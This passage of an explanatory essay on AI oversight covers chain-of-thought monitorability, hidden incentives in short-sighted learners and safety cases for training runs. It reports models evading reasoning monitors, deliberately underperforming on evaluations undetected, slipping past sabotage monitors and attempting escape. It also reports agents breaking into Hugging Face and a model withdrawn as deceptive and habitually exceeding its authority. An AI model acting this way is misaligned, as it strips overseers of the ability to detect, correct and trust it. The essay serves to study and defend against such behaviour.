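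By September, it had. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship. On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. These numbers aren't comparable with the March ones, because longer reasoning is harder to control, but all three models took the same test.

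OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, says that Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. However, OpenAI notes that most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The lower flag count is hard to interpret on its own, because a model that hides its intentions better would also receive fewer flags.

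The trend has continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its safety report, which AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Monitors that could read both its reasoning and its actions still caught particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models that predicted the next token better after pretraining (those with lower *perplexity*) were better at solving problems without written reasoning, as were models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control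 over the reasoning. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, call their measures of both abilities imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they scale up.

The finding about reinforcement learning is the opposite of the March finding. The two studies may have used different kinds of training, but a forecaster extrapolating from the March result would have expected more training to keep reasoning honest. The finding about pretraining matters more for the argument of Korbak and colleagues. Developers lower perplexity simply to build better models, and the finding means that doing so can reduce the need to write reasoning down, even if no one changes the reward or the graders.

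Astra's architecture may also have played a part. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example ran its layers three times per token, the 1,000-step problem would take only four passes and three written tokens. The experts Fortune cited worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each cause contributed.

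Developers could also put monitorability into the objective. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Bakker and Anwar describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for its *mutual information* with the model's output, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If a model answers "yes" or "no" equally often, reasoning that always reveals the answer carries one bit of information, and reasoning that reads the same either way carries none. The method needs no labels and no monitor, and it improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately damaged.

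This makes the property a feature of the optimum instead of leaving it to the training path, as VICReg's variance term does for varied outputs. However, a private code that always reveals the answer to someone who knows the code also carries one bit. The objective rewards informative reasoning, but whether that reasoning is informative to people still seems to depend on the ordinary English the model learned in pretraining.

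### A learner that ignores the future

Short-sightedness can also protect people. A system that recommends news articles might be scored on how accurately it predicts which article a user will click. It could raise its score by predicting better, as its designers intend, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. If the system learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation, it has no way to learn to change its users.

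Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call such an incentive *hidden*: the behavior would improve performance, but the learner would not pick it up however much it trained. They built small environments to find out what brings hidden incentives out. In one of them, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't observe. These are the rewards:

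| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last time | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last time | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward now but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. The designers want a short-sighted learner, so the right behavior is to defect. Cooperation is the sign that the learner has begun to give up immediate reward for later reward.

Let $q$ be the probability that the learner cooperates. Its average reward per step is

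$$J(q) = q - \tfrac{1}{2}q - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(q-1),$$

where the first $q$ is the benefit of having cooperated last time and $-\tfrac12 q$ is the cost of cooperating now. This average rises with $q$ at a rate of 1/2. But a policy gradient that counts only the present reward treats the last move as given, so the first term drops out and the slope becomes −1/2. The update has the same size as the slope of the average reward and the opposite sign. BYOL's update does something similar when it treats the target as a fixed number. Ordinary training therefore drives $q$ toward zero, and the learner settles for −0.5 per step when it could have had 0.

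Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a method called *population-based training* that many developers used to tune settings such as the learning rate:

1. Train a group of learners side by side for a fixed number of steps.
2. Compare their rewards on the last of those steps.
3. Replace the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, weights included.
4. Change the learning rates at random and start again.

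Each learner still trains only on its present reward. But a learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05 on the step that counts, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45, so the outer loop tends to copy the cooperator. Training pushes every learner toward defection, but in large groups the effect of selection was often strong enough to outweigh this. Shorter intervals between rounds of selection also made cooperation more common. Without the outer loop, the learners almost never cooperated.

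A prediction task showed the same pattern. The learner had to guess two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best guess was zero for each. But guessing more than 0.5 for the second number made the first one perfectly predictable at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing zeros gives an average squared error of 2 per step, and guessing just over 0.5 for the second gives about 1.25 once the effect sets in. Plain gradient descent kept the second guess near zero, while population-based training could push it up.

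A learner can also lose its short-sightedness without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from its past rewards and mostly picks the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set it to count only the present reward and used no outer loop, but in 3 of 5 runs it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeats its last move, it mostly experiences cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. The estimates for the two actions can end up nearly equal, and the learner keeps cooperating.

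To remedy this, they rotated the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited another. Cooperation fell to near the ordinary level, though it still reached 20% in one setting with a small group and selection after every step. The remedy failed in a larger simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training made predictions more accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. A fix can therefore work in a simple test and still fail where designers would want to use it. The simulation does not show how large the effect is on a real news site, because its recommender could influence users by construction.

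### Checking what a property depends on

Anyone who relies on readable reasoning, short-sightedness or SimSiam's varied outputs should list the settings that produce the property, state which changes would remove it, and measure it often enough to notice if it disappears. In the two-number model, the list includes weight decay, because the useful state no longer exists when weight decay is above a known threshold. Nobody can calculate a threshold for the other properties, so the last column of this table matters more for them.

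| Property | What it depends on | What could remove it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied encoder outputs | weak weight decay, a wide encoder | stronger weight decay, a narrow encoder, more data | spread of the outputs |
| Need to write reasoning down | a limit on how much a model can compute per token | better pretraining, looped layers | problems solved without written reasoning |
| Reasoning that people can read | pretraining on human text, graders that don't read the reasoning | long reinforcement learning, penalties that reach the reasoning | how often a monitor catches planted misbehavior |
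| Ignoring effects on future inputs | updates that count only the present step | selection among learners, another learning rule | cooperation in a game like Krueger and colleagues' |

Tests exist for the two rows about reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model grade how easy the reasoning is to follow and how much of the work it covers, which takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests of monitorability itself and of how it changes with thinking time, reinforcement learning and pretraining. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets for these tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

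A measurement becomes less reliable if developers select on it. Korbak and colleagues point out that using monitors to find and fix flaws in training environments might put evolutionary pressure on the reasoning over several training runs, with the developers' choices acting as an outer optimization loop. Suppose that 60% of training runs produce a model that behaves well, 35% produce one that misbehaves and says so in its reasoning, and 5% produce one that misbehaves without saying so. If developers discard every model that the monitor flags, the share of misbehaving models falls from 40% to about 8%. That is a large improvement, but the monitor can't catch any of the misbehaving models that remain, and passing it no longer helps to distinguish them from the good ones. Developers would need to check the remaining models with a test that they had not used for selection.

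### Safety cases before training

Developers usually test a model after training it. That may be too late for a property that training can remove, and training a very capable model can itself be dangerous. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI described how developers could make a safety case for a training run before starting it.

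Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as concerning whether a system is safe enough to deploy. A safety case for a training run has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, so it has to rest on evidence about training instead of tests of that model. The developer has to show which settings produced the property in earlier models, identify which of them this run changes, and specify a measurement that will be used to stop the run if the property is lost. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes parts of such a system, including checks of monitorability during training and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

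Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement under which Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems, will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will assess claims including that training did not incentivize subversion and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest reading the first claim broadly, because an assessor who studied only the reward and the update rule would have approved the prisoner's dilemma learner and missed the effect of selection among learners.

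The main objection is that competition weakens this kind of restraint. Keeping reasoning readable means giving up some efficient architectures, and OpenAI's monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. According to Fortune, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, raised this objection in a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Kokotajlo argued that even if OpenAI goes no further with architectures that make reasoning less legible, others might.

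OpenAI has paused training and canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company in a close race can hold back. But Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI canceled the release because the model was deceptive and habitually exceeded its authority. OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, even though it announced a loss of monitorability at the same time. Developers seem more willing to act on misbehavior they can observe than on a decline in their ability to observe it.

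Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor models better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he published OpenAI's own perplexity figures while conceding that they help competitors. A shared limit would remove the advantage of moving first, which one company's promise can't do. But perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, so companies would need a common test and a way to check each other's results. OpenAI has also asked for rules that don't depend on agreement among companies. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls on the US Congress to make national safety requirements mandatory.
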